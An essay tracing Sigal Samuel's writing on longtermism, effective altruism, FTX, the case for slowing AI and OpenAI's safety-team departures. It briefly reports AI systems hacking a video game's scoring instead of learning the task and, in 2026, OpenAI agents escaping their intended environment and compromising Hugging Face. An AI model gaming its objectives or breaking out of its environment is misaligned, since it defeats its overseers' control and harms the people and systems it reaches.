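# Sigal Samuel on longtermism and slowing AI, 2022 to 2026

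## 2022: Samuel's criticism of longtermism and effective altruism

Sigal Samuel is a senior reporter at Future Perfect, a section of the American news site Vox, and writes mostly about artificial intelligence, neuroscience and the ethics of both. She was previously religion editor of The Atlantic, according to Interfaith America's profile *Sigal Samuel*, and has a philosophy degree from McGill University, according to WPR's *Sigal Samuel*. In September 2022 she published a long critique of longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Six months later she argued for slowing AI development. Whether the two positions are consistent depends largely on what she objected to in 2022.

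Samuel covered AI before longtermism was widely reported in the news. In April 2022 she wrote for Vox about why it is so hard to make AI systems fair and unbiased, a concern about people alive now.

Longtermism grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. EA began in the late 2000s with the question of how people with means could have the most measurable impact, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022). Its early answers included malaria prevention and cash for the very poor. Some of its philosophers then began to focus on people not yet born. Steele (2022) writes in *Longtermism* that the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" in 2017. In August 2022, MacAskill published a book about it, *What We Owe the Future*, which Elon Musk endorsed.

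Samuel was criticising a movement from which her own section, Vox's Future Perfect, took much of its outlook. Vox's author page *Kelsey Piper* describes the section as "effective-altruism-inspired". In the section's first year, kbog (2018) called its output EA-associated journalism and named the Rockefeller Foundation as the funder, in a post on the movement's own forum titled *Response to a Dylan Matthews article on Vox about bipartisanship*.

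### Three stations on one line

Samuel (2022) structured the whole of *Effective altruism's most controversial idea*, published on 6 September, around the "train to Crazy Town", an effective altruist joke about arguments in which each step looks reasonable but the conclusion is absurd. The essay divides the train's route into three stops. The economist Tyler Cowen also raised the image with MacAskill in the Conversations with Tyler episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*.

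Samuel accepts weak longtermism, the view that the future deserves more weight than it gets. She writes that anyone who worries about climate change probably holds this view already, since a child born in 2100 matters no less than a child born in 2000. Governments often act otherwise, and some use an explicit discount rate that values future people less.

Strong longtermism holds that the future matters more than anything else. MacAskill and his Oxford colleague Hilary Greaves argued for it in a 2019 paper, based on how many people could live in the future. If humanity lasts as long as the Earth stays habitable, at least 1 quadrillion people are still to come. Even if the chance of that is only 1 percent, the expected number is 10 trillion, more than a thousand for every person now alive. If all of them count equally, effects on them far outweigh effects on us. Greaves and MacAskill wrote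 that one could often ignore all the effects of an action in its first 100 or even 1,000 years, except to break ties. They cut that passage in 2021. MacAskill told Samuel they feared it was misleading, but she thought it accurately stated what the argument implies.

The last view Samuel describes, which she calls galaxy-brain longtermism, is that the future matters enough to justify taking big risks to make it utopian. MacAskill told her he thinks this view is mistaken.

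Samuel used the stations partly to defend MacAskill. She wrote that some of his fiercest critics attack strong longtermism, when his book mostly recommends the weak kind. But he also told her that he was sympathetic to the strong kind and thought it probably right. The book may be a poor guide to the movement. According to Asterisk's *What We Owe The Future*, effective altruists who shared MacAskill's worldview complained that his account of its priorities didn't match what most longtermists were doing.

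### The objections to strong longtermism

Samuel's complaint about tiny probabilities concerns expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. She quotes an example from a philosopher's critique in which a donor can either save a million lives today or cut the probability of premature human extinction by 0.0001 percent (one in a million). In the example, avoiding extinction would save at least 8 trillion lives.

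One millionth of 8 trillion is 8 million, so the bet on preventing extinction beats the certain rescue by eight to one, and by this reasoning the donor should let a million people die. If the calculation includes only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, one millionth is 8,000, and the certain rescue wins by 125 to one. The answer depends on how many unborn people are counted, and the two options break even at a total of 1 trillion people. Samuel thinks expected value works for a gambler in a casino but fails at this scale, like a butterfly net on a beluga whale.

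MacAskill agrees that tiny chances of enormous value would be a bad basis for action, which philosophers call the fanaticism problem, but he denies that the problem applies to the risks he cares about. He cites AI researchers who expect AI to surpass human intelligence within decades and see a 5 percent chance that this will lead to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. On those figures, a person is more likely to die from AI than in a car crash.

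Samuel called MacAskill's reply fine as far as it goes, but said it makes strong longtermism "surprisingly weak in practice". That is a little hasty, because the reply shortens the list of projects a strong longtermist may fund without settling how much money they should get. Someone could accept the shorter list and still give everything to work on AI and pandemics. Her criticism is stronger if she means that the philosophy has become unnecessary. A 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn.

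The next objection is that nobody can predict the effects of an action one year out, let alone a thousand, so spending heavily on the far future makes no sense. Greaves and MacAskill concede much of this and call the problem moral cluelessness. They propose looking for "lock-in" opportunities, where a good result, once achieved, tends to last, such as international norms on nuclear weapons or regulation of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Samuel replies that if longtermists may act only where an action looks good in most imaginable futures, they end up doing what weak longtermists would do anyway.

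Her last objection, about justice, is stronger because it concerns how much to take from people who need help now. MacAskill writes that the ends do not always justify the means, and that nobody should violate the basic rights of present people for the sake of future ones. But he told Samuel that moving some money from present to future causes violates no one's rights. She disagrees, or at least thinks a reader reasonably could. Withholding money for health care or housing harms people by omission, and if those are basic rights in a world this rich, the omission may be wrong.

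Greaves told Samuel that she feels awful walking past a homeless person but still believes longtermist causes are the better use of resources, because future people are more numerous and more neglected. She also compared committing fully to her own philosophy to standing on a pin over a chasm, because the effort might achieve nothing when it could certainly have done good nearby.

Samuel acknowledged that effective altruists had always spent most of their money on near-term causes, and far more on global health than on AI safety. But she worried about the movement's direction, as new donors were arriving and philosophers were urging governments to spend more on the future. MacAskill says on the last page of his book that he does not know how much people today should sacrifice for the future. Samuel thought this was the question that mattered, and that without an answer strong longtermism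 was ordinary intergenerational justice "with more math".

### The total view and the temptation to rush

Moving from strong longtermism to galaxy-brain longtermism requires accepting the total view, which holds that adding people with good lives makes the world better in itself. MacAskill found this view unintuitive at first but came to accept it. He writes that if future lives are good enough, a civilisation that lasts twice as long or is twice as large is twice as good, which gives a moral case for settling space. His colleague Nick Bostrom goes further and imagines colonised galaxies with vast numbers of happy simulated people.

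Samuel rejects the total view. She says well-being matters because there are creatures who feel it, and that valuing it apart from them is a category error. She cites the philosopher Jan Narveson, who favours making people happy and is neutral about making happy people. The charge of a category error is probably too strong, because a defender of the total view can agree that well-being always belongs to someone and still think it good that they exist. Narveson's neutrality is the better objection, and many people share it. Dropping the total view removes the case for a bigger civilisation, and most of the 8 trillion lives in the extinction example no longer count as a loss. The deaths of the 8 billion people an extinction would kill still matter, and there is still a reason to care how AI treats whoever lives after them.

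Samuel worried about the practical consequences of the last station. She quoted Isaiah Berlin, who argued that people pursuing a utopia can justify any sacrifice if they believe it will make mankind happy forever. She applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most kinds of intellectual work. She warned that people set on a multiplanetary utopia might invest in building AGI even though they regard it as a top existential risk, because they think humanity cannot do without it.

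MacAskill imagined the same sort of person, a Silicon Valley enthusiast who sees a 5 percent chance of dying in an AGI catastrophe and a 10 percent chance of utopia, and who rushes ahead. If the only choice is between building AGI now and never building it, the gamble has positive expected value whenever the gain from utopia is more than half as large as the loss from catastrophe. Someone who believes in a future galaxy full of happy people will readily conclude that the gain is large enough.

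If delaying AGI makes it safer, longtermists should be patient, because a utopia that arrives some decades late loses almost nothing of a future that lasts millions of years. MacAskill drew that conclusion himself. He told Samuel that he doesn't want an impatient person building AGI, and that perhaps humanity must delay the technology to make it safer, even if that means it "doesn't come in my lifetime".

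In September 2022, Samuel had already presented the case for delay to her readers through MacAskill, longtermism's best-known advocate. She did not argue for it herself, and the essay does not propose slowing AI. She worried about who would act on these ideas. She asked MacAskill whether his distinction between caring about the far future and letting it override every other moral constraint was too subtle for excitable people in the technology industry. He said that might be accurate.

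### Worrying about AI without longtermism

The essay's clearest statement on AI comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to EA. Cotra had joined the movement to help people suffering now. She felt partly attracted to the longtermist argument and partly "bullied" by it, and it led her to consider causes she would have thought strange, including AI. Her own research later persuaded her that AI posed a non-trivial risk of extinction and that AGI could arrive as soon as 2040. On that timeline, she said, "you don't need to be an extremely intense longtermist to buy into AI risk".

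Samuel agreed, at least about the timing, remarking that 2040 is hardly a long-term concern. The remark is brief and comes in a passage mostly about how to divide charitable money, but it matters for reading her later work because it separates the danger of AI from the philosophy she was criticising. A reader could accept all her objections to strong longtermism and have as much reason as before to fear a catastrophe within twenty years. Samuel reported Cotra's estimate and MacAskill's 5 percent but didn't indicate how likely she herself thought that catastrophe was.

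Cotra's convenient discovery about AI did not solve Open Philanthropy's problem. The organisation had hundreds of millions of dollars to give away and no agreed way to weigh future people against present ones, or people against animals. Maximising expected value would mean giving all the money to longtermist causes. Even if a funder thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that longtermism is the right view, the 10 trillion expected future people in the strong longtermist's calculation still count as the equivalent of 100 billion beneficiaries, compared with 8 billion people alive now.

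Cotra's alternative was worldview diversification, which splits the budget among moral outlooks according to how plausible the funder finds each one. A funder with 40 percent credence in longtermism, 30 percent in a human-centred concern for the present and 30 percent in an animal-inclusive one would start by dividing the budget in those proportions. Cotra would then move some money towards unusually good opportunities and add a bonus for the outlook under which the most is at stake, which in practice is longtermism. The funder doesn't have to measure the outlooks in a common unit, so none prevails merely because it counts more beneficiaries.

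Samuel preferred this to using expected value alone, but said it would be a mistake to stop there. Somebody has to decide which outlooks get a share and how plausible each one is, and she considered those decisions political.

Samuel drew on Carla Cremer, an Oxford scholar who had written *Democratising Risk* with Luke Kemp. In the paper, they object to tying the study of humanity's survival to a niche belief system championed by an unrepresentative and powerful minority. Cremer wanted bottom-up control of funding, money for critics, and citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people hear the facts, debate and decide together. Without such changes, critics of orthodox longtermism might keep quiet for fear of losing grants or jobs.

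The concern was plausible in 2022, when EA had roughly $26.6 billion behind it. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried had set up the Future Fund to pay for work on the long-term future, and MacAskill helped decide where its money went. Flynn, whom MIT Technology Review called the movement's first political candidate, ran for Congress in Oregon that year on longtermist themes such as preventing pandemics, but lost the Democratic primary.

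Samuel credited the Future Fund with trying to spread its power. Its regranting programme gave selected people budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars to distribute as they saw fit. She cared more about whose ideas shaped longtermism than about money, since there was plenty for both near-term and long-term projects. Whose ideas shaped it mattered to her partly for reasons of justice and partly because many people from different backgrounds should produce better answers than a small elite.

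Samuel developed this demand for a public say more than any other part of the essay in later years, when she turned to public consent to AI itself. The demand is also separate from her objection to the moral arithmetic, since someone could fully accept strong longtermism and still think that a handful of donors should not decide for everyone.

### The collapse of FTX

Two months later Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. In Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022), Dylan Matthews wrote that it had been a $32 billion company and that Bankman-Fried lost at least $1 billion of clients' money after secretly moving it to a hedge fund he also owned. A New York court convicted him in November 2023 on seven counts of fraud and money laundering, New Statesman (2023) reported. He was sentenced to 25 years in prison, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried's mom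 tried to explain her son to the judge* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

Samuel's article on the collapse, "Effective altruism gave rise to Sam Bankman-Fried. Now it's facing a moral reckoning", came out on 16 November 2022. Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) quotes her account of how Bankman-Fried, as a student, had lunch with MacAskill and said he wanted to work on animal welfare. MacAskill persuaded him to get rich and give the money away, which EA calls earning to give. Samuel then asked whether Bankman-Fried had reasoned that such good ends justified risking his customers' savings.

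She posed that as a question, and the evidence is mixed. The same day, her colleague Kelsey Piper published an interview in which Bankman-Fried agreed that "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front. Many readers took him to be disowning effective altruism. The philosopher Eden Lin, commenting at Daily Nous, thought he was disowning only his earlier statements that one shouldn't do unethical things for the greater good. If Lin is right, Samuel's guess is more plausible. Other commenters disputed that reading, and the blog post itself expressed doubt that anybody had ruined FTX to maximise utility.

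An earlier exchange, which the philosopher Avram Hiller quoted in the same discussion, shows at least how Bankman-Fried thought about risk. Tyler Cowen had asked him whether he would repeatedly play a game with a 51 percent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would, with a small caveat. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02, so playing again always raises it. After ten rounds the expected value is up by about 22 percent, but the chance that anything survives is about one in 840. His answer is close to the thinking of the traveller Samuel had described in September, who would accept any gamble if the prize was large enough. The exchange doesn't prove that this thinking led him to take his customers' money.

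Few effective altruists seem to have answered Samuel directly, and her September essay appears to have drawn no published reply from a leading figure. The clear exception is Singer (2022), the philosopher whose work on poverty inspired the movement. He quoted the question about ends and means from her FTX article in a column that Common Dreams (2022) republished.

Peter Singer replied that the principle that ends sometimes justify means cannot be to blame, since nearly everyone accepts it. He thought people were right to lie to the Gestapo to protect the Jews they were hiding. He also defended Booker T. Washington, who misled white donors about what his institute taught and so gave Black students an education they would otherwise have gone without. Singer considered Bankman-Fried's alleged deception different because it was unnecessary and reckless, endangering Bankman-Fried's wealth, the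 causes he meant to fund and the movement itself. A wise utilitarian, in Singer's view, knows that honesty is the best policy.

Singer's reply only partly answers Samuel. He is right that "the ends justify the means" explains little by itself. But on his account the deception was wrong largely because its bad results were foreseeable, and a man who overrates his own odds can dismiss that objection. MacAskill was firmer in public, writing that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose ends-justify-means reasoning and that the movement had stressed honesty and common-sense moral constraints for years. Two of the movement's most prominent philosophers thus gave different answers to the same charge, and Daily Nous doubted that MacAskill could defend his in its simple form.

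As guest host of Vox's podcast The Gray Area, Samuel also interviewed Holden Karnofsky, chief executive of Open Philanthropy and one of the movement's most powerful people. The episode, *Can effective altruism be redeemed?*, covered EA's ties to utilitarianism and the reforms it might need. Four days before Samuel's September essay, Karnofsky had published a warning that maximisation is perilous. He argued that EA's core ideas constantly tempt people into trouble and that only the moderation of the people involved keeps them out of it. After FTX, he wrote that he would now be less reassuring about how well they avoid that trouble. His argument is close to Samuel's own point about the train. The episode's references also include Cremer's proposals for structural reform.

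Samuel's employer had a connection to the scandal. In August 2022 Bankman-Fried's family foundation, Building a Stronger Future, awarded Future Perfect a grant for a reporting project planned for 2023. The grant was worth $200,000, according to Matthews's Vox article. Samuel disclosed it in her September essay, in the passage that questioned how much influence Bankman-Fried's money had over the field. Vox paused the project after the collapse. The grant is a fair reason to read Future Perfect's coverage of EA with some care, but its influence is hard to see in Samuel's essay, which criticised Bankman-Fried's power while his foundation was still funding Future Perfect.

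## 2023: her argument for slowing AI, and whether it contradicts the criticism

On 20 March 2023, Vox published Samuel's *The case for slowing down AI*. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before, Microsoft had put a chatbot into its Bing search engine in February, and Google and Baidu were rushing to release competing products. Samuel argued that the industry should deliberately slow down. She wrote that nobody can uninvent the nuclear bomb, but catastrophic AI does not exist yet, so people can still choose not to build it.

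Samuel explained the danger through the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users want rather than something subtly different. In her example, a system told to count the atoms in the universe might kill everyone to free up the world's computers. She admitted this sounds far-fetched but pointed out that researchers had documented more than 60 smaller cases, including programs that hacked a video game's scoring system instead of learning to play.

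Samuel cited a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers as evidence of how likely disaster was. Nearly half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI's impact would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. The research group AI Impacts repeated the survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These estimates are opinions, and knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert in forecasting its effects, but the probabilities are far higher than those in the one-in-a-million gambles she had criticised in 2022.

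### Three objections and her answers

Samuel took many of her counterarguments from Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, who had published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) three months earlier. Grace was writing for people who already feared extinction from AI. She thought they had embraced the enormously difficult task of designing a safe superintelligence but dismissed the difficult task of persuading people not to build a dangerous one. She was also more tentative than Samuel. She had no strong view on whether anyone should slow some AI research, but she thought the first guess should be "probably" and that the idea deserved more thought.

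Technologists often told Samuel that progress is inevitable, so if they don't build something, someone else will. She replied with examples from Grace. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Early genetic engineers organised a moratorium on their own work and then accepted rules on which experiments to run. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, though no treaty forbids it. Grace also points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

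This is a good answer to the claim that slowing a technology is impossible. It is a weaker argument that slowing is wise, since a vaccine ban during decades of mass deaths looks more like a warning against it. The comparison with AI is also loose, as Samuel acknowledged, because medicine has ethics boards and a tradition of caution, and the technology industry has neither.

Two of her proposed remedies, regulation and public disapproval, could plausibly change what companies do. A third, giving academics cheap computing power, came from the AI company Anthropic. It might produce better research, but it isn't obvious why it would slow progress. She also suggested publishing less, and cited the physicist Leo Szilard, who persuaded some colleagues to keep nuclear research secret in the 1930s. As Samuel acknowledged, Szilard then came to fear a German bomb and helped start the American programme.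 That history leads directly to the objection about China.

A Microsoft executive told her that the United States could not slow down because Chinese institutions would not. One of Samuel's replies cited Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who said that AI is more like electricity than a bomb, so how countries use it matters more than who gets it first. That is sensible about most AI, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of the article, because if the fear is of a single system that could end humanity, it matters a great deal who builds it first and how carefully. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, offered better evidence when he said that China might even move more slowly than the United States, because its government wants technology it can control.

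Samuel borrowed Grace's argument that winning a race to build AI is worth little if the AI kills the winner. In Grace's simplest model, two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. If building is safe, each player does better by building, regardless of what the other does. Grace then adds a 50 percent chance that building destroys everything both players own. A player who builds alone now expects to lose 1 unit, so each does better not to build if the other doesn't. If the other does build, building is still the better choice, with an expected loss of 6 units instead of 10.

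The model's result depends heavily on the 50 percent chance of destruction, which Grace chose for illustration. With the same payoffs, holding back is the better response to a restrained rival only if that chance is above 45 percent. At the 5 percent MacAskill cited in 2022, a player would have to consider extinction at least 17 times as bad as losing the race. Many people would, since the citizens of a defeated country would still be alive. But however bad extinction is, building is the better response in the model to a rival who builds regardless, unless the chance of destruction exceeds 90 percent.

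The case for slowing down in a race depends on getting the other side to slow down too. Grace thought this was possible because the reasoning applies to both countries. If only fear of China stops the United States from slowing down, China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the United States to agree. Samuel pointed to nuclear non-proliferation, which has gone better than many people feared. For people pessimistic about diplomacy, she mentioned restricting China's access to advanced chips, but conceded that this might make an agreement harder to reach.

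The remaining objection is that researchers need advanced AI to learn how to make it safe, just as people in the age of horses could not have written good rules for cars. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, had replied in 2018 that people in the age of horses might still have thought of seat belts and of agreeing which side of the road to drive on. Cotra told Samuel that she would have had more sympathy for the objection ten years earlier, before large language models existed. Grace said there was already plenty to study, starting with what happens inside these systems.

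That was probably Samuel's strongest answer in 2023, because nobody could explain how the existing models worked. But it doesn't settle when a slowdown would do the most good. Someone can agree that useful research can be done now and still think researchers would learn more from a month of work on a more dangerous system.

### Why gradual progress beats a long pause

Cotra asked Samuel to suppose that transformative AI, meaning AI able to automate the human work behind rapid scientific and economic growth, was 20 years away. She described three ways those years might go:

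- AI capabilities shoot up over the next two years.
- All work on capabilities stops for 18 years, then resumes and produces a huge jump in two.
- AI improves gradually over the whole 20 years.

The immediate jump gives society no time to adapt. The long pause gives it time, but computers keep improving meanwhile, so the jump at the end could be even faster. Cotra preferred gradual improvement and compared it to flattening the curve of Covid-19 infections so that hospitals could cope.

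Later work supports the worry about computing power building up during a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets out a simple model in which a laboratory pauses and then resumes exactly the path it would have followed. In this model, the pause is worthwhile if it reduces the danger ahead by more than the danger the laboratory runs while waiting. Growing computing power breaks the assumption that the path stays the same, since a laboratory that waits has more computing power when it restarts.

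This is in some tension with Cotra's own ideal, which was to halt for five to ten years, make systems slightly more powerful, and then halt again. Hardware would also improve during each halt. Her plan works only if something limits how much more powerful systems become each time work resumes, and a rule that only pauses development doesn't do that.

Later in March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, released an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter described AI developers as locked in an "out-of-control race", according to Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, and its signers included the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Samuel's proposal was less specific and would last much longer. Little hardware would accumulate during a six-month pause, but there would also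 be little time for safety research or new laws.

### Whether the argument depends on the far future

A reader can accept the March article's argument without caring about people who will live in a thousand years. Samuel made this explicit with the example of a hiring tool. Amazon trained an algorithm to find applicants like those it had hired before, and it learned to reject women. The algorithm did what its makers had programmed it to do, but presumably not what they wanted. Samuel considered this a small-scale case of the alignment problem, and wrote that anyone worried about such bias already had enough reason to want AI development to slow down.

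The comparison works as an explanation of alignment, since in both cases a system pursues a measurable stand-in for the real goal. But the hiring software example supports her call for more regulation better than her call to slow AI in general. A city could ban biased hiring software without affecting how fast OpenAI trains its next model, and slowing OpenAI would not fix software that employers already use.

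The extinction argument also works without counting future people. If a slowdown reduced the risk of extinction from 5 to 4 percent, it would save 80 million expected lives among the 8 billion people now alive, enough to justify a large sacrifice. Samuel could therefore reject strong longtermism in September and support slower AI in March without contradicting herself. She had already reported a similar point from Cotra in the 2022 essay.

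Her objection about prediction is harder to reconcile with her argument for slowing AI. In 2022 she doubted that anyone could foresee the effects of an action even one year ahead, and by that standard nobody can be confident that slowing AI will help. Samuel can reply that it is sensible to go slowly when people can't see far ahead. That is a fair defence of gradual progress, which lets people catch mistakes early and correct them, but a weaker defence of any particular law or treaty.

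### The cost of delay to people alive now

Longtermists can be patient about AI because a few decades hardly matter to a future of millions of years. Someone who gives up longtermism also gives up that reason for patience. People alive now could lose everything from a delay, because some of them will die before the benefits arrive. Grace had noticed this in 2022, when she listed the less altruistic motives for not slowing AI and included the fear of dying just before the arrival of a technology that could have saved one's own generation.

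About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI ended all deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, each year of delay would mean 60 million more deaths. The one-point reduction in extinction risk, equivalent to saving 80 million lives, would then justify a delay of only 16 months. If the risk started at 5 percent, eliminating it would justify a delay of at most six years and eight months, which is shorter than the maximum length of Cotra's first halt. Choosing gradual progress over a jump in the next two years means waiting 18 years longer, which would be justified only if the jump were at least 13.5 percentage points more likely to kill everyone.

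The result depends mostly on how many deaths advanced AI is assumed to prevent. If it prevented only one death in ten, the same one-point reduction would justify more than 13 years of delay. Gradual progress would also deliver some of the medical benefits along the way. Still, Samuel's article covers the possible benefits of AI in a few lines, and a writer who puts living people first should have given them more attention.

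People who modelled AI risk were familiar with this problem. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to establish longtermism, developed the argument at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

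Bostrom considers only people who exist now. He assumes they have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately gives them a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. In his basic model, launching immediately is best at a starting risk of 5 percent, even if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. If research halves the risk each year, the best wait is 6.8 months at a starting risk of 5 percent and 2.6 years at 20 percent.

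These waits are too short, even on Bostrom's own assumptions about the benefits. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that one person in 40 dies every year from the start. The real figure is about one in 130, because most people now alive are not yet old. With the real death rate in his formula, the 6.8 months becomes roughly two years and four months. This weakens his result but doesn't overturn it, since immediate launch is still best at 5 percent if research removes only a tenth of the risk each year.

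Bostrom also disagrees with Samuel about when to slow down. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the finished system to test. In one version of his model, AGI is five years away by default and the initial risk is 5 percent. The best plan in that case is to build AGI immediately if possible, then pause for about three and a half months before using it. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on his guesses about how fast safety research would progress, and whether competing companies would actually pause is at least as important as how much they could learn by doing so.

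He says the analysis does not support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including secret military projects and a sudden jump when the pause ends. Cotra has the same worry about a sudden jump after the long pause.

### Replies to Bostrom

Critics objected most to Bostrom's account of what living people want. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit argued that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves this out. Another commenter said that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he was working out the consequences of one moral view, which he didn't endorse as the whole truth. A defender pointed to falling birth rates as a sign that most people care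 much more about their living families than about distant descendants.

Kulveit's point helps Samuel more than a return to longtermism would. Someone can think that unborn people have no claim to be born and still respect a living parent's wish for humanity to continue. Nobody in the discussion could measure how strong that wish is compared with the wish to be cured of cancer.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complained that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thought that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He suspected that most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life. His view on consent is close to Samuel's demand in 2022 that a small elite should not decide humanity's future.

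Her other 2022 principles are harder to reconcile with slowing AI. She argued then that withholding money for health care can wrong people by omission. If AI could cure the dying, a policy that delayed the cure would raise the same complaint. She can answer that a possible cure that might also kill everyone is very different from a hospital bed. I find no contradiction in that answer, but it requires judging how large the risk and the benefit are, and she doesn't do that in the March article.

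### From near-taboo to public debate

The early responses on record from people close to effective altruism were friendly. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller called the article "an excellent piece" on the day it came out and praised its answers to what he called industry propagandists. An online group for effective altruists set it as the reading for a beginners' meeting, *EA Anywhere Discussion*. The meeting's announcement received no comments. The choice of reading shows that somebody thought the article a good introduction, but it is little evidence of whether the article changed anyone's mind.

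Even people in the movement who accepted that AI could kill everyone disagreed about whether to slow it down. Grace summarised the objections of the blogger Scott Alexander, who feared that a slowdown would mostly restrain the careful American companies and let reckless ones win. He also worried that campaigning for it would damage friendships between safety advocates and AI developers, which had helped persuade the companies to take safety seriously. Others thought that fast progress now might make later progress smoother.

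Samuel wrote in 2023 that the idea of slowing AI was "practically taboo" in the technology industry. That was no longer true by September 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development the month before, after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised the company Hugging Face. Three and a half years of work with more advanced systems had evidently not produced the safety expected under the third objection.

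Executives and researchers who thought they could not safely slow down alone were urging governments and rivals to restrain the whole field. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was skeptical and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

The objection about China had barely changed by September 2026, when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios.

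## May 2024: her reporting on the departures from OpenAI's safety team

In July 2023, four months after Samuel argued for slowing AI, OpenAI set up the superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI smarter than humans. The company publicly promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who had helped invent the training method that made chatbots useful.

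In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it could not rely on him to be candid. Sutskever voted for the firing and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part. Sutskever and several other directors lost their seats, including Helen Toner, whom Samuel had quoted in 2023 on competition with China.

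Sutskever and Leike resigned on Tuesday 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI presented a version of ChatGPT that could talk. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, and Hetzner (2024) took this to mean he was not leaving over safety. Leike at first wrote only that he had resigned, but on Friday he said he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, his team had struggled to get computing power, and safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

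### What Samuel reported

Samuel's article came out that same Friday, 17 May, under a headline that began "I lost trust". The quote is from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher on OpenAI's governance team, and describes his view of the company's leaders. Samuel had already argued 14 months earlier that OpenAI and its competitors should slow down.

In *Why the OpenAI Team In Charge of Safeguarding Humanity Imploded*, Samuel wrote that the departures might have less to do with pessimism about technology than with "pessimism about humans", and about Altman in particular. Many people on social media had joked "What did Ilya see?", suggesting that Sutskever had left because of a terrifying secret breakthrough. Samuel counted at least five other safety-minded employees who had quit or been pushed out since November.

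Kokotajlo was her main on-the-record source. He told her he had joined hoping that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, and that he and many colleagues slowly realised it would not. He left in April without signing the company's exit agreement. According to The Decoder, he said this cost him a sum equal to at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. The sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it doesn't show he was right about OpenAI.

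Her unnamed sources described a slower process, a loss of trust in Altman that one compared to dominoes falling one by one. She also wrote that employees stopped believing OpenAI would do what it said or valued what it claimed to value. Part of the reason was that Altman was raising money from autocratic governments such as Saudi Arabia for a new chip company. Safety-minded staff wondered why someone who cared about building AI safely was in such a hurry to collect the hardware that speeds up its development.

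The blog post *Sutskever and Leike Out at OpenAI* (2024) disagreed with her there, saying that wanting chips is not a bad sign. For most companies it isn't, since a laboratory needs chips for safety research too. But the plan to expand the world's supply conflicted with how OpenAI had earlier described its safety concerns, as a commenter pointed out in the LessWrong discussion *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*. Many more chips would also increase the chance of the sudden jump that Cotra feared.

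Samuel's account of Sutskever is the least secure part of her reporting. He had not criticised the company in public, and he praised Altman in his farewell message. One LessWrong commenter objected that it would reflect badly on Sutskever to express confidence in OpenAI if he had none. Details that emerged in 2026 support Samuel's account. Before the attempt to fire Altman, Sutskever had helped compile about seventy pages of messages and documents for the board, and in his memos he accused Altman of lying and of deceiving people about safety procedures. He evidently distrusted Altman in 2023, but that doesn't prove this was why he left six months later.

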